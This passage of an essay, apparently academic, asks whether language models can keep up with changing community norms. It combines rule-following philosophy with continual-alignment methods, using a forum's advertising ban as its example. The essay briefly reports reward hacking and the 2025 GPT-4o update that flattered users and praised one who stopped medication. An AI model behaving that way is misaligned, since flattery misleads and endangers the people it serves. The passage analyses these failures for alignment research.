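What the forum's corpus lacks therefore depends on how the word "advertising" works. If it works like "tigroo", the ban may already have covered the kettle review in January 2024, and the threads lack only the argument that would have shown this. The members' silence about the copied catalogue praise in 2023 may have been a mistake, in which case a model that learned from it learned the mistake too. Even the 2022 reply permitting affiliate links could have been an error, if the moderator didn't know how commissions were affecting the reviews. If "advertising" works like "box", the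 corpus lacks new conventions, which no argument could have supplied in advance. The word probably works partly in each way. Members can be wrong about whether a shop wrote a post, but whether the ban extends to unpaid praise looks more like something for the forum to decide.

### Correction as decision

The sociologists Barry Barnes and David Bloor think people have to decide every case, a position they call finitism and set out with John Henry in *Scientific Knowledge* (1996). Anyone who has learned a word has met a finite number of things that people apply it to. The next thing always resembles those in some respects and differs in others, and the earlier applications do not determine which respects matter. Somebody has to judge, and that judgment becomes another example for later cases. Later users can revise any classification, even one that once seemed beyond dispute.

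Finitists think training, practical aims and pressure from others explain why people mostly agree on how to classify things. They deny that a meaning laid out in advance makes the agreed classification correct. In *Wittgenstein, Rules and Institutions* (1997), Bloor treats rules as institutions, like money. A metal disc is a coin because people treat it as one and expect others to, and a rule exists in much the same way.

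For a finitist, a corpus ending in January 2024 lacks every application of the ban since that date, however routine. When a shop posts a sales pitch in February and the moderators remove it, they have extended the ban to one more case. Nobody notices the extension because nobody disputes it, and a model will predict it easily. The kettle review is different because the moderators could well have ruled either way. Nobody had classified the catalogue posts in 2023, so for a finitist there was no fact yet about whether they broke the ban. The moderators' claim that the ban had "always" covered such posts is, on this view, part of how they win acceptance for a new ruling.

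Finitism is the most radical version of the community view, yet it gives little reason to think the model's cutoff date is the problem. Even for moderators who remember every ruling up to this morning, past applications don't determine the next one, any more than the corpus does. They can rule on the kettle review because members accept their rulings, not because they have read more threads. Finitism also makes it harder to say what is special about affiliate links, where the moderators had already ruled the other way. To a finitist, reversing an entrenched ruling differs only in degree from ruling on a new case, though it may take more effort and meet more resistance.

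### Judges and precedents

Robert Brandom rejects the choice between discovering a norm and making it. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he argues that norms come from people treating one another's performances as correct or incorrect. Someone who asserts something takes on a commitment, and listeners keep track of what else it commits her to and whether she is entitled to it. Brandom calls this scorekeeping.

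In later work on Hegel, Brandom illustrates the idea with judges in a simplified common-law system, who have only earlier decisions to go by. A judge with a new case decides which precedents bear on it and which of their features mattered, which gives her some power over the past. But she has to justify her ruling as what those precedents required. Her ruling then becomes a precedent itself, with only as much authority as later judges give it, and they will ask whether she was faithful to the decisions she inherited.

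The judge justifies her decision by presenting the earlier ones as gradually revealing a rule that was there all along, so she sees herself as finding the rule. Brandom accepts both this description and the one a historian looking at the whole series would add, that each ruling made the rule more definite.

The moderators do something similar in 2025. Before 2024, they had deleted posts that a manufacturer had paid for and whose writers had never tried the products. Those rulings left open which fault mattered. When the moderators delete the kettle review, they make lack of experience the reason for the earlier deletions, so the ban then covers the catalogue posts as well. A corpus that ends in January 2024 contains the earlier rulings but not the later decision about which fault justified them.

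On Brandom's account, a moderator who wants to forbid affiliate links in 2024 has to deal with the reply from 2022. She can admit that she is changing the rule, or argue that the reply was a mistake because it never fitted the other rulings. Whether the forum changed its norm or corrected an old error then depends partly on which explanation later moderators accept. Moderators in 2030 can treat the kettle ruling in the same way, so no cutoff date would give a complete record.

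A natural objection is that the latest judge always decides what a norm requires, because nobody has overruled her yet. Brandom can reply that she is only claiming authority, which later judges may refuse to grant. This answers the objection, but it doesn't help a member who wants to know today whether she may post.

### Meaning that later use completes

George Wilson traces the paradox to an assumption that Kripke's sceptic shares with his opponents, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls classical realism. It holds that a speaker or community first singles out a property and then attaches a word to it, after which the property determines which uses of the word are correct. Wilson thinks the sceptic has shown that nobody can single out properties in this way without already having language. He concludes that there are facts about meaning, but that they take shape over time.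 Verheggen objects that this diagnosis is too narrow. She thinks the paradox comes from taking any standard of correctness to be independent of how people would describe it, whether that standard is an abstract property or a feature of the world around them.

Other philosophers have reached a similar view, known as temporal externalism, by a different route. Tanesini (2014), in *Temporal externalism*, defines it as the view that the content of what someone thinks or says at a given time depends on her community's linguistic practices after that time. Jackman (1999) illustrates this with a story in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*. On an isolated island, all birds fly and nothing else does. The islanders call these creatures "aves", and believe that all aves are alive and that only aves can fly. Then an islander sees a plane. If he first sees it in the air, he calls it an ave, and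 when it lands he realises that not all aves are alive. If he first sees it on the ground, he says it isn't an ave, and when it takes off he realises that other things can fly.

In both versions, Edwin thinks he has used the word in one sense all his life, and Jackman argues that he is right. If Edwin first sees the plane flying, "ave" always meant flying thing, and if he first sees it parked, "ave" always meant bird. Jackman argues that accepting this is a small step for anyone who already accepts that other people's past usage helps determine what a speaker means, since today's speakers will be part of somebody else's past.

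Jackman puts limits on what later use can do. An equilibrium is a consistent set of beliefs and applications that people could reach by sorting out conflicts in how they use a word. It is accessible if it

- preserves enough of the entrenched beliefs and applications, and
- has no competitor that preserves significantly more.

Later use can select among the equilibria that were accessible at the earlier time. If people move to one that was not accessible then, they have changed the word's meaning. Jackman calls a word's extension (the set of things it applies to) "settled" at a moment if it is the same in every possible history that runs through that moment. If the future is open, the extension of "ave" was unsettled until Edwin met the plane.

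This gives the forum a usable test. Both readings of the ban fit every ruling up to January 2024, so both were accessible, and the 2025 ruling decides between them. The catalogue posts therefore broke the ban in 2023, although this was not yet settled at the time. A reading that forbids affiliate links was not accessible, because it did not fit some rulings that competing readings did, so forbidding the links in 2024 changed the norm.

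In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman applies temporal externalism only when people change how they use a word for epistemic rather than pragmatic reasons. If the moderators redefined "advertising" just to save themselves work, their new usage would not show what the word had meant before.

This version of the community view leaves the largest gap in the corpus, because the corpus would lack the later corrections that partly fix what its words mean. But the moderators of January 2024 lacked those corrections too.

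Jackman admits that many people find this view hard to believe. One objection is that it makes the future cause the past. He replies that later use helps to constitute the practice a speaker was taking part in, rather than causing it. For example, someone who said in 1995 that Bill Clinton would win re-election in 1996 spoke truly because of what happened later, even though the election did not cause anything to happen in 1995.

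Gary Ebbs objects that adding future speakers' usage cannot settle what a word denotes, because future speakers, like present ones, can be wrong however firmly they agree. Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, replies that usage can determine meaning without always being correct. Perhaps the right interpretation of a word is the one that makes as much as possible of what people say with it true, and some of their firmest habits could still be mistaken under that interpretation.

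Ebbs also points out that any amount of usage leaves more than one interpretation open. If a word's meaning must settle every possible case, usage can never fix that meaning. Jackman suggests treating the assumption that meaning settles every case as a practical commitment that guides how people use language, instead of a description of fact. On this view, forum moderators who insist that the ban settles whether each post is allowed would be committing themselves to settle it. That plausibly describes what moderators do, but it also makes "the ban always covered this" sound more like a policy for talking about the past than a fact about January 2024.

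### Objections to the community view

Kripke's sceptic can question a whole forum as easily as one person doing addition. The moderators have together made finitely many rulings, and he can invent a deviant rule that fits them all. Blackburn and Boghossian both argue that a community faces the same problem as an individual. If one person's dispositions don't determine whether they mean plus or quus, a thousand people's won't either. Boghossian adds that people share many of their errors. On a dark night, almost anyone might mistake a certain cow for a horse, so the whole community is disposed to misapply the word "horse".

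Defenders of the community view reply in different ways. Kripke never offered agreement as the missing fact. Finitists accept that past practice leaves the next step open and build their theory on it. Brandom denies that anyone could construct norms out of facts that involve no norms, because the assessments people make are themselves correct or incorrect. Pettit relies on people's shared tendency to group the same things together, which brings back the problems with dispositions. None of these replies shows that adding more people or more years would supply the fact that the sceptic demands. The forum can settle the kettle review without that fact, because it has moderators whose ruling the members will accept.

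If agreement makes conduct correct, it also seems that a whole community can't be wrong. A lone member who complained that everyone was applying the ban unfairly to newcomers would be mistaken about the ban. Kripke denied that his Wittgenstein defines the right answer as the one nearly everyone would give. Pettit can say that something is hindering everyone's judgment at once. Brandom denies that the verdict of the community as a whole is privileged. On his account, each member distinguishes what others take to be correct from what is correct, and can do so even when she is outnumbered. A finitist can say only that a later community may condemn an earlier one, with no neutral standard to decide between them.

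If a community can be unanimously wrong about a norm, its latest corrections are evidence of what the norm requires, but they don't settle it. A newer corpus therefore isn't necessarily better, because the newer rulings may include new mistakes.

A last objection is that a person living alone seems able to follow a rule. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984), and Colin McGinn, in *Wittgenstein on Meaning* (1984), argue that a "practice" in Wittgenstein's sense has to be repeated but need not be shared. Suppose a castaway cuts a notch in a stick every morning. One day she remembers that she missed a notch when she was ill, and she adds it. She appears to have broken a rule and corrected herself without anyone else's help. Kripke responds that people who describe her this way are taking her into their own community and applying its criteria to her. Pettit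 allows that an isolated individual might notice that her responses vary and learn what interferes with them, but thinks this is unlikely to happen reliably.

The castaway's case makes it harder to argue that a machine cannot follow rules merely because it has no community, since she has none either. Her case does little to weaken the claim that the forum's ban depends on the forum, because that ban is a shared norm and she has nobody to share one with.

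### Following a norm and conforming to it

Researchers have used these ideas to argue that language models lack something that no amount of text would give them. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, distinguishes acting in accordance with norms (norm conformance) from treating them as reasons that people can offer, request and challenge (norm participation). An image-captioning model that outputs "tiger" for pictures of tigers conforms to a norm. A person who tells a friend "there is a tiger" also commits herself to there being one. The friend can object that the animal has spots and is therefore a leopard, or he can reject the norm itself and ask who decided that people should use the word that way. She then has to defend what she said or give way.

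Such exchanges are common in ordinary talk. Schlangen cites a comparison of several languages in which speakers tried to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes, and research on infants in which about half their early attempts to communicate led to some repair. Occasionally the dispute reaches a court. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes are vegetables for tax purposes, although botanically they are fruit.

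Schlangen considers the objection that a sufficiently accurate model would never need correcting, so nobody could tell whether it was participating in norms or only conforming to them. He replies that this assumes the training data contains a single correct set of norms, which is unlikely for a category like "weed". That is a good reason to doubt that a single correct set exists, but it concerns disagreement among people, which a model could learn to describe without taking a side.

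Schlangen was also writing about the systems of 2022. He hoped for systems that could explain themselves and react to corrections, and today's chatbots do both within a conversation. But a correction doesn't change the underlying model, so it is lost when the conversation ends unless other software stores it.

*Asymmetric Communication* sets a stricter standard, drawing on Brandom. To take part in a practice, a system would need a position in which others can challenge and sanction it, and it bears the consequences when they withdraw its entitlements. No test of behaviour can show that a system has such a position. At present, people judge a system's outputs, and people and institutions answer for them. Greater capability would not change this, although the paper leaves open whether future institutions could.

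Other writers who apply Wittgenstein to AI focus more on training. If people learn rules by seeing others use them, a model might learn better from examples of many people carrying out the same instruction in different settings, along with information about their backgrounds and cultures. This could help with instructions whose usual application nobody has written down. But the model would not learn how to apply a rule in a situation that nobody has met before, since there would be no examples.

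Discussions of this kind tend to confuse the claim that a language model is not itself a rule-follower with the claim that its outputs will go wrong. *Asymmetric Communication* does this when it discusses hallucinations, the false statements that models produce fluently. It argues that models make no commitment to truth, and infers that better training alone cannot fully eliminate hallucinations. That conclusion may be true, and the paper cites separate research supporting it, but it doesn't follow from the lack of commitment, since a pocket calculator makes no commitments either and still adds correctly.

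The paper's treatment of other failures is more convincing. It compares reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, to metal fatigue in aircraft. Metal fatigue is real even though aircraft have no goals, and engineers can reduce it without first deciding whether an aircraft follows rules. The same could be true of a system's false statements.

Getting a norm wrong also doesn't show that someone is outside the practice. Suppose a moderator spends 2024 at sea and comes home believing that affiliate links are still allowed. She is as much a participant as her colleagues, and she makes the same mistake as the frozen model for the same reason. Her colleagues will correct her within a day, and she will remember the correction. Whether anyone can correct the model in the same way depends on how its developers update it.

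An argument that models will go wrong therefore needs premises about how models work. LaCroix (2024) offers some in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*. Developers train a system on an objective function, a formula that stands in for what they want, and any such formula leaves out some of what they value. People coordinate complicated aims by talking, and LaCroix argues that robust alignment between people and machines will require linguistic communication too. Experiments could provide evidence for or against that claim, but not the claim about rule-following.

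Participation matters more for the kettle review. If the moderators' ruling is what makes the ban cover the review, a model that answers beforehand has no fact about the ban to get wrong. It can only forecast the ruling, and even a correct forecast doesn't settle whether the ban covers the review. The moderators' deletion does settle it, because members treat their decisions as rulings. Members could come to treat a model's deletions the same way. According to *Asymmetric Communication*, those deletions would then have whatever standing the members gave them, and the people who run the forum would still be accountable for them.

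## The view that continual feedback can close the gap

Supporters of continual feedback propose to keep collecting people's judgments after the cutoff and updating the model with them. On this view, nobody has to decide whether the 2025 ruling on the kettle review revealed what the ban on advertising already required or settled it for the first time. Developers only have to update the model with the ruling soon after the moderators make it. Stańczak and colleagues similarly argue, from their comparison with incomplete contracts, that no single stage of alignment planned in advance will be enough.

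A program that stops learning can make poor choices once people's preferences change. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, studied programs that choose which of several chatbot answers to show each user and then learn from the user's rating. They proved that if preferences shift and a program doesn't adapt, its total shortfall against the best available choices grows in proportion to time. In one simulation, they reversed some users' preferences. A program that had learned the old preferences and then stopped learning scored 0.480, worse than choosing at random (0.537).

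### How developers can update a model

The most direct method is to retrain the model on newer text. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning, reports that retraining from scratch is too expensive to do often. It is cheaper to continue training the existing model on the new text. This is awkward for norms because the forum's threads from 2024, in which moderators delete affiliate links, are few compared with the years of threads in which the links stayed up. Predicting the next word doesn't by itself require a model to work out which practice is now in force.

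Developers can also repeat the rating stage with raters who judge by today's standards, then refit the reward model and run reinforcement learning again. They usually train the model to maximise

r(x, y) − τ × (distance from a reference model)

on average, where r is the reward model's score. The distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of an earlier, trusted version, and τ sets the price of moving. As *Controllable AI* (2026) points out, this anchor limits how far a model can drift but does not repair a reward that has gone stale. It can even slow a correction down. If the trusted version permits affiliate links, the penalty pulls the new version towards permitting them too.

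A third method keeps the old judgments but counts them for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, work with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. They multiply the training loss for a judgment made at time t by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a judgment counts half as much as one made about 14 steps later. As γ approaches 1, the method turns back into ordinary training.

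To test this, Son and colleagues took survey questions on global issues and, over 100 steps, shifted the preferred answers from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. At the end, the weighted method identified the currently preferred answer more than 60% of the time, against about 55% for methods that ignored time. In other tests, the gap reached 20 points when most preferences had recently flipped. When preferences didn't drift, the weighted method did as well as the ordinary one. These results are encouraging, but the drift was artificial, with differences between countries standing in for change within one society. The experiments also used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023.

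Age is also only a rough guide to which judgments no longer hold. Most of the forum's rulings against shops promoting their own goods are old, but all of them still hold. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy designed their program to forget selectively. It tracks how much evidence it has about each combination of features in an answer. When a user's rating differs from the prediction by more than that user's recent average error, the program lowers its confidence only about that answer's combination of features. It then experiments more where its confidence has fallen. With 1,500 users and 21 language models to choose from, it scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate, though the experimenters had again simulated the changes of preference.

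The last method gives the model the current rules when someone uses it, without retraining it. A developer stores the moderators' rules and adds the relevant ones to the prompt whenever a member asks a question, so rule changes take effect right away. For affiliate links, this is surely the easiest fix. But the prompt has to contain the rule itself. Son and colleagues also tried adding only the time step to each prompt, and it made no meaningful difference. Developers can supply new examples instead of rules, as *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes for reward models. Its method also uses the time people take to choose, because their choices alone are not enough to determine what they prefer.

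### Forgetting a norm and giving one up

Neural networks that learn one thing after another tend to lose the earlier things, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in alignment by training a model on six sets of preferences in sequence, covering helpfulness, harmlessness, following instructions and truthfulness. They scored the model by averaging two measures of word overlap with reference answers and a grade from another language model.

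| Training method | Average change on earlier tasks by the end | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another | −13.36 | 22.34 |
| CPPO, an earlier method for continual alignment | −8.40 | 25.89 |
| Replaying stored examples | −4.46 | 32.22 |
| LifeAlign | +0.91 | 37.67 |
| All six tasks at once | not applicable | 38.00 |

LifeAlign performs almost as well as training on all the tasks together. It replays some old examples and gives less weight to those the model already gets right. After each task, it also compares the new changes to the model with those from earlier tasks and halves the part that overlaps, on the assumption that this is where new learning would damage old.

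That method is good for adding norms but could be bad for replacing them. Li and colleagues aim to keep the model aligned with every earlier set of preferences, but when the forum starts to forbid affiliate links, the model has to drop the earlier preference. A model that correctly stopped permitting the links would do worse on a test made from the 2022 rulings, and the usual measure would record this as forgetting. Chen and colleagues distinguish forgetting, where good behaviour decays, from conflict, where two norms are incompatible, and find that most methods address only forgetting. Somebody still has to decide which norm takes precedence, which they call "a continual arbitration problem".

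Some of the losses from updating a model are clearly unwanted. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much a model's average score on general tests drops after training on preferences. The forum's assistant should not get worse at arithmetic because the moderators have banned a kind of link. The order of updates can matter as well. Chen and colleagues compared training methods on ordinary language tasks, and a simple sequential method averaged 34.48 with the tasks in one order and 55.79 in another. Methods that gave each task its own small module varied much less. A forum makes rulings in whatever order disputes come up, so a model that depends heavily on the order would be hard to trust.

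### Tracking a moving target

Even with perfect memory, a system that learns from judgments faces a trade-off between having enough of them and having recent ones. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of the forum's members currently approve of affiliate links. Members' judgments arrive one at a time, and she averages the latest n. The typical chance error in an average of n yes-or-no answers is at most 0.5/√n, so if opinion stood still she would use every judgment she had. But suppose the share who approve falls by D with each new judgment. The judgments in her average are about n/2 steps old on average, which puts the result out by about nD/2. Adding the two gives a total error of roughly

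0.5/√n + nD/2

The first term shrinks as n grows, and the second one rises. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, that is, where 0.25/n^(3/2) = D/2. Solving for n gives

best n = (1/(2D))^(2/3)

smallest error = 0.75 × (2D)^(1/3)

If D is 0.0001, approval falls by one percentage point every hundred judgments. The error is then smallest, at about 4.4 percentage points, when n is about 292. Averaging only 50 judgments raises the error to 7.3 points, mostly because of chance. Averaging 5,000 raises it to 25.7 points, almost entirely because the average includes so much old opinion.

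If opinion drifts eight times faster, the best n falls to about 73 and the error doubles to about 0.088. Because D is the drift per judgment, not per week, the developer could halve her error by collecting eight times as many judgments a week. Cutting it to a tenth would take a thousand times as many, so past some point buying more judgments is a poor way to keep up. If she knew that the trend was steady, she could do better by extrapolating it, but people's opinions seldom change that steadily.

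Learning theorists have proved that the cube root holds much more generally. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) recounts a result that Long published in 1998, about learning a yes-or-no rule while the source of the examples changes by at most Δ from one example to the next. The expected error is at most of the order of

(νΔ)^(1/3)

where ν, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the learner's stock of possible rules is. Barve and Long showed that this bound is tight, so no cleverer method can beat it across the board. The balance in the developer's example also turns up in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026), for rules that sort cases by a weighted score. There too, the best number of recent examples grows as Δ^(−2/3).

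*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) gives a bound on the error that shrinks with the square root of the drift instead of the cube root, which is better when drift is slow. The bound applies when every label follows the rule in force at the time, which assumes that moderators make no mistakes. The developer also does not have to know D in advance. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) describes a method that chooses n from the data and does nearly as well as it would with the best value.

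Rules often change abruptly, and an average of past rulings is slow to reflect the change. Suppose the moderators forbid affiliate links one Monday and apply the new rule without exception. An average of the last 292 rulings will still favour the links until the moderators have made 146 new ones, whereas a sentence in the prompt stating the new rule would have worked that Monday.

All of this mathematics assumes that at each moment there is a target independent of the judgments, either the true share of members who approve or a true rule that the labels follow with some noise. Son and colleagues assume a true reward function at each time and a known limit on its total change. The assumption of a target is harmless when the developer is estimating how many members approve, but less so when she wants to know what the ban requires. A dispositionalist can take the target to be what the moderators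 would say if asked. For a finitist, who thinks that people have to decide every case, there was no fact about the kettle review until the moderators ruled, so an estimate made before then could not be accurate or inaccurate.

### Judgments that mislead

Counting recent judgments more heavily also assumes that a new judgment differs from an old one because something relevant has changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how steady people's moral choices are. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated six of the pairs twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same pair changed about 6 to 20% of the time, more often for hard pairs. The sessions spanned two weeks at most.

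Some participants seemed to have simplified their reasoning and come to rely on fewer facts about the patients. Others' answers varied more or less at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow someone who has reconsidered and ignore someone who was tired, but the choices alone don't show which has happened. A method that favours recent answers will favour the latest one in either case. Averaging over many people removes much of the random variation, as the 0.5/√n term implies, but it doesn't correct a fault that most raters share.

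OpenAI ran into such a fault in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot praising terrible business ideas and applauding a user who had stopped taking medication. The company withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users in small trials had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery, and it released the update.

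OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the episode isn't a clean experiment on user ratings. The explanation is plausible all the same. People rate an answer as soon as they have read it, and *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that such ratings reward immediate approval, before anyone has seen how the advice turns out. In the terms of the developer's formula, flattery adds a third error, b:

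0.5/√n + nD/2 + b

Neither more ratings nor fresher ones reduce b, because the ratings measure something other than what she wants to know.

Since then, OpenAI has added tests for flattery to its release checks and has committed to holding back a model over behaviour problems. When training GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers for flattery and used the scores as part of the reward. It reported that flattery was 69% lower among free users and 75% lower among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. These remedies seem to have worked fairly well, but they came from staff rather than from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Staff looked at what the ratings were rewarding and decided that some of it should not count.

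### What a correction leaves open

Suppose the forum's raters never tire and have no taste for flattery. In spring 2024, a moderator deletes a new member's warm review of a blender and leaves the note "not allowed here". The review contains an affiliate link and is the member's third post that day. The deletion shows that something about the post was wrong, but not whether it was the link, the warmth, the number of posts or some combination of these. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's program would lower its confidence about the combination of features it had found in the post. The correction would affect other posts depending on which features the program already used.

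Further deletions narrow down the possible rules. If the moderators also delete an old member's dry, solitary post containing a link, the link was probably the reason, though many rules would still fit the deletions. Giving a reason helps more than deleting a post without explanation, but a note reading "no paid links" still leaves members to work out whether a discount voucher counts as payment.

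Supporters of continual feedback can reasonably reply that a model doesn't need to find the one correct rule. Someone who means quus by "plus" does no harm until she has to add a number of 57 or more, and then somebody corrects her. A model that people keep correcting needs only to do well on the cases that come up and to recover quickly from mistakes. This reduces the sceptic's problem to a few mistakes each time the model's reading of a norm differs from the community's, and people get by in much the same way.

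The reply is strongest when mistakes do little harm, such as leaving a forum post up for a day after it should have been removed. It is weaker when a mistake is irreversible, or when one model gives thousands of people the same wrong answer before anyone objects.

Some delay is unavoidable even when a model can learn a change from feedback. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that summarises product reviews to suit each reader. When the experimenters gradually shifted a simulated reader's interest from one aspect of the products to another, both versions of the system lagged behind, because feedback came only after each summary. Faster updating can shorten such a lag, but it can't help with an open case such as the kettle review, because there was no verdict to learn from until the moderators ruled. The developers could have collected members' arguments and forecast the ruling, but by then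 the model's own answers might have begun to affect what the members thought.

The 2025 ruling raises a further difficulty because the moderators also applied it to the catalogue posts from 2023, which nobody had objected to at the time. A method that discounts old judgments treats that silence as correct then and out of date now. If the moderators are right, the silence was a mistake from the start, and the developers should relabel those examples instead of giving them less weight. The choice makes little difference to predicting the next deletion, but it matters if a member asks whether she broke the rules in 2023, perhaps because the moderators are about to suspend her for repeated offences.

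### Demski's proposal

Abram Demski's research agenda *Learning Normativity* (2020) is the proposal that takes these problems most seriously. His main example is language. Speakers can state only some of the rules of English, the rules they state don't quite fit how people talk, and people make mistakes that a learner should not copy. Children still learn the language without a perfect standard to check themselves against. Demski wants machines that can learn what people approve of in the same way.

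Such a system would not treat any feedback as perfect. When a moderator deletes a post, it would count the deletion as evidence but allow that the moderator may have clicked the wrong button. If the moderators then explained that they often regret deletions made during heated arguments, the system would give those deletions less weight, including ones it had already learned from. If a member then pointed out that the moderators mostly admit such regrets when somebody popular has complained, the system would have to revise how it decides which deletions to trust. Demski wants it to be able to learn at every such level, and to accept criticism of both its answers and how it reached them. A system like this could have used the testers' unease about GPT-4o to reinterpret the thumbs-up ratings, a task OpenAI's staff had to do by hand.

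*Normativity* (Demski, 2020) gives the philosophical basis for this view. Demski accepts that a description of someone's values is made true by something like what she would actually do in various situations, which is roughly what dispositionalists say. But as a guide to what she should do, he writes, "there is no ground truth for human values". In his view, there is only a process of updating, which can revise any particular judgment, including judgments about what makes a process of updating legitimate.

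If feedback needs interpreting, so does feedback about how to interpret feedback, which looks like the regress that Kripke's adder faced. Bunthut, a commenter on the post, objected that the proposal still needs a formal system with its own assumptions, and that such a system could not revise all its beliefs. Demski agreed that there could be "a rigid learning system underlying it". He compared this to a computer, whose fixed hardware puts few limits on the programs people can run.

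So the regress stops at a mechanism whose way of taking feedback nobody has justified. Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, finds none of its responses to the regress satisfying. Learning a mapping from what people say to what they mean restates the problem, since people's feedback on the mapping is imperfect too. A single principle for all levels, such as preferring simple explanations, leaves open what would correct mistakes in applying it. A level that accepts feedback about itself depends heavily on where it starts, and two such systems might examine themselves and reach different conclusions. The review adds that a research agenda doesn't have to solve the problems it sets out. It also objects to the example of English, which has no single correct usage. Journalists and novelists follow different norms, and getting better at one kind of writing doesn't bring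 anyone closer to an ideal for all kinds.

Demski's most promising answer is his suggestion, in a reply to Shimi, that people can stop giving explicit feedback once the machine's uncertainty about their values matches their own closely enough. This doesn't refute the sceptic, but people don't refute him either. Wittgenstein's speakers run out of reasons and simply go on, and they can talk to one another because they go on in the same way. Demski's machine would also need to go on as people do after the feedback stops. Whether it would is partly an experimental question, which nobody can test until the machine is built. Demski sketched a first design, using programs that choose at random among the better options instead of always taking the one with the highest score. The design learned the programs' settings by the same means. According to the review, it failed to meet his own requirement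 that the system be able to reinterpret feedback.

### Asking before answering

A system of the kind Demski describes would at least be unsure about the kettle review. It could tell the member that the forum hasn't settled whether people may post praise for things they have never used, and pass the question to a moderator. This is the most natural addition to continual feedback for open cases, since it lets a moderator rule before a dispute arises.

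The simplest policy compares costs. Let q be the probability that the system's best guess matches the eventual ruling, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × L > c

Suppose a system's forecast of how the moderators will rule has an 80% chance of being right. If a wrong guess takes up ten minutes of their time and a question takes up one, guessing takes up two minutes on average, so the system should ask. The case for asking is stronger if many members are likely to have the same question, because one answer serves them all.

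The policy works only if the system can recognise an open case. The kettle review is one, but it reads like hundreds of enthusiastic reviews that the moderators left up. A program that measures its uncertainty by how much similar material it has seen will be confident about the review and miss what sets it apart, which is that the writer never touched the kettle. Developers could train several models on the same threads and have the system ask whenever the models disagree. That would catch some open cases but miss those where all the models favour the same reading, as they may well do if they share a design.

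Asking also uses up people's attention. If a chatbot answers a million questions a day and one in a hundred raises an open case, people have to answer ten thousand questions a day. Those people also need the authority to answer. A member who wants to post the review will say it's allowed, but she doesn't have the authority to decide that. Even a moderator's hurried reply may be only a personal opinion that colleagues would reject if they discussed it.

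If the chatbot declines to write the review until the moderators have ruled, it in effect imposes a ban on such reviews for that member, whereas writing the review with a warning attached in effect treats them as permitted. A person in the same position faces the same choice, but their decision affects one post, while a widely used chatbot would apply its interim policy to every forum that had not yet decided.

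## The view that norms should be updated by deliberation

Supporters of deliberative updating think the people affected by a chatbot's interim policy should decide it together, by discussing and revising the system's written principles. Stańczak and colleagues see the cases that developers cannot specify in advance as an opportunity to involve more people in deciding how a model should behave.

One argument for deliberation is that ratings leave out people's reasons. A member who gives a thumbs-down to the chatbot's praise of the kettle may think it dishonest, find it badly written, or prefer another kettle. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that pooling such reactions confuses people's judgments about a particular norm with their preferences all things considered. In a discussion, she would have to give her reason, and other members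 could reply. If she said that readers rely on these reviews to buy kettles, someone might suggest keeping the review with a label saying that its writer had never used the kettle, which a rater couldn't do if the only choices were "leave it up" and "take it down".

Discussion may also give a decision an authority that a forecast lacks. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) draws on the work of the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who suggests that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a fair procedure. This matters most for open cases such as the kettle review, where the forum mainly needs a decision that people will follow.

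### A constitution from public votes

Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, trained what they believe was the first language model to use principles collected from the public. They recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had never come across generative AI. Each participant used Polis, a website for gathering opinions, to vote on at least 30 statements about how a chatbot should behave. They could agree, disagree or pass, and could then add statements for others to vote on. Participants wrote 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they judged irrelevant.

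Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement s by its "group-aware consensus":

GAC(s) = P(agree with s in group A) × P(agree with s in group B)

Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, a statement needs support in both groups. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. The researchers arrived at that cutoff by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic was already using.

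They reworded the chosen statements as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Then they used constitutional AI to train two otherwise identical models, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's. The two documents shared about half their concepts, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, and the two models did about equally well at mathematics and general knowledge. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this work to the constitution for Claude 3, which it released in March 2024.

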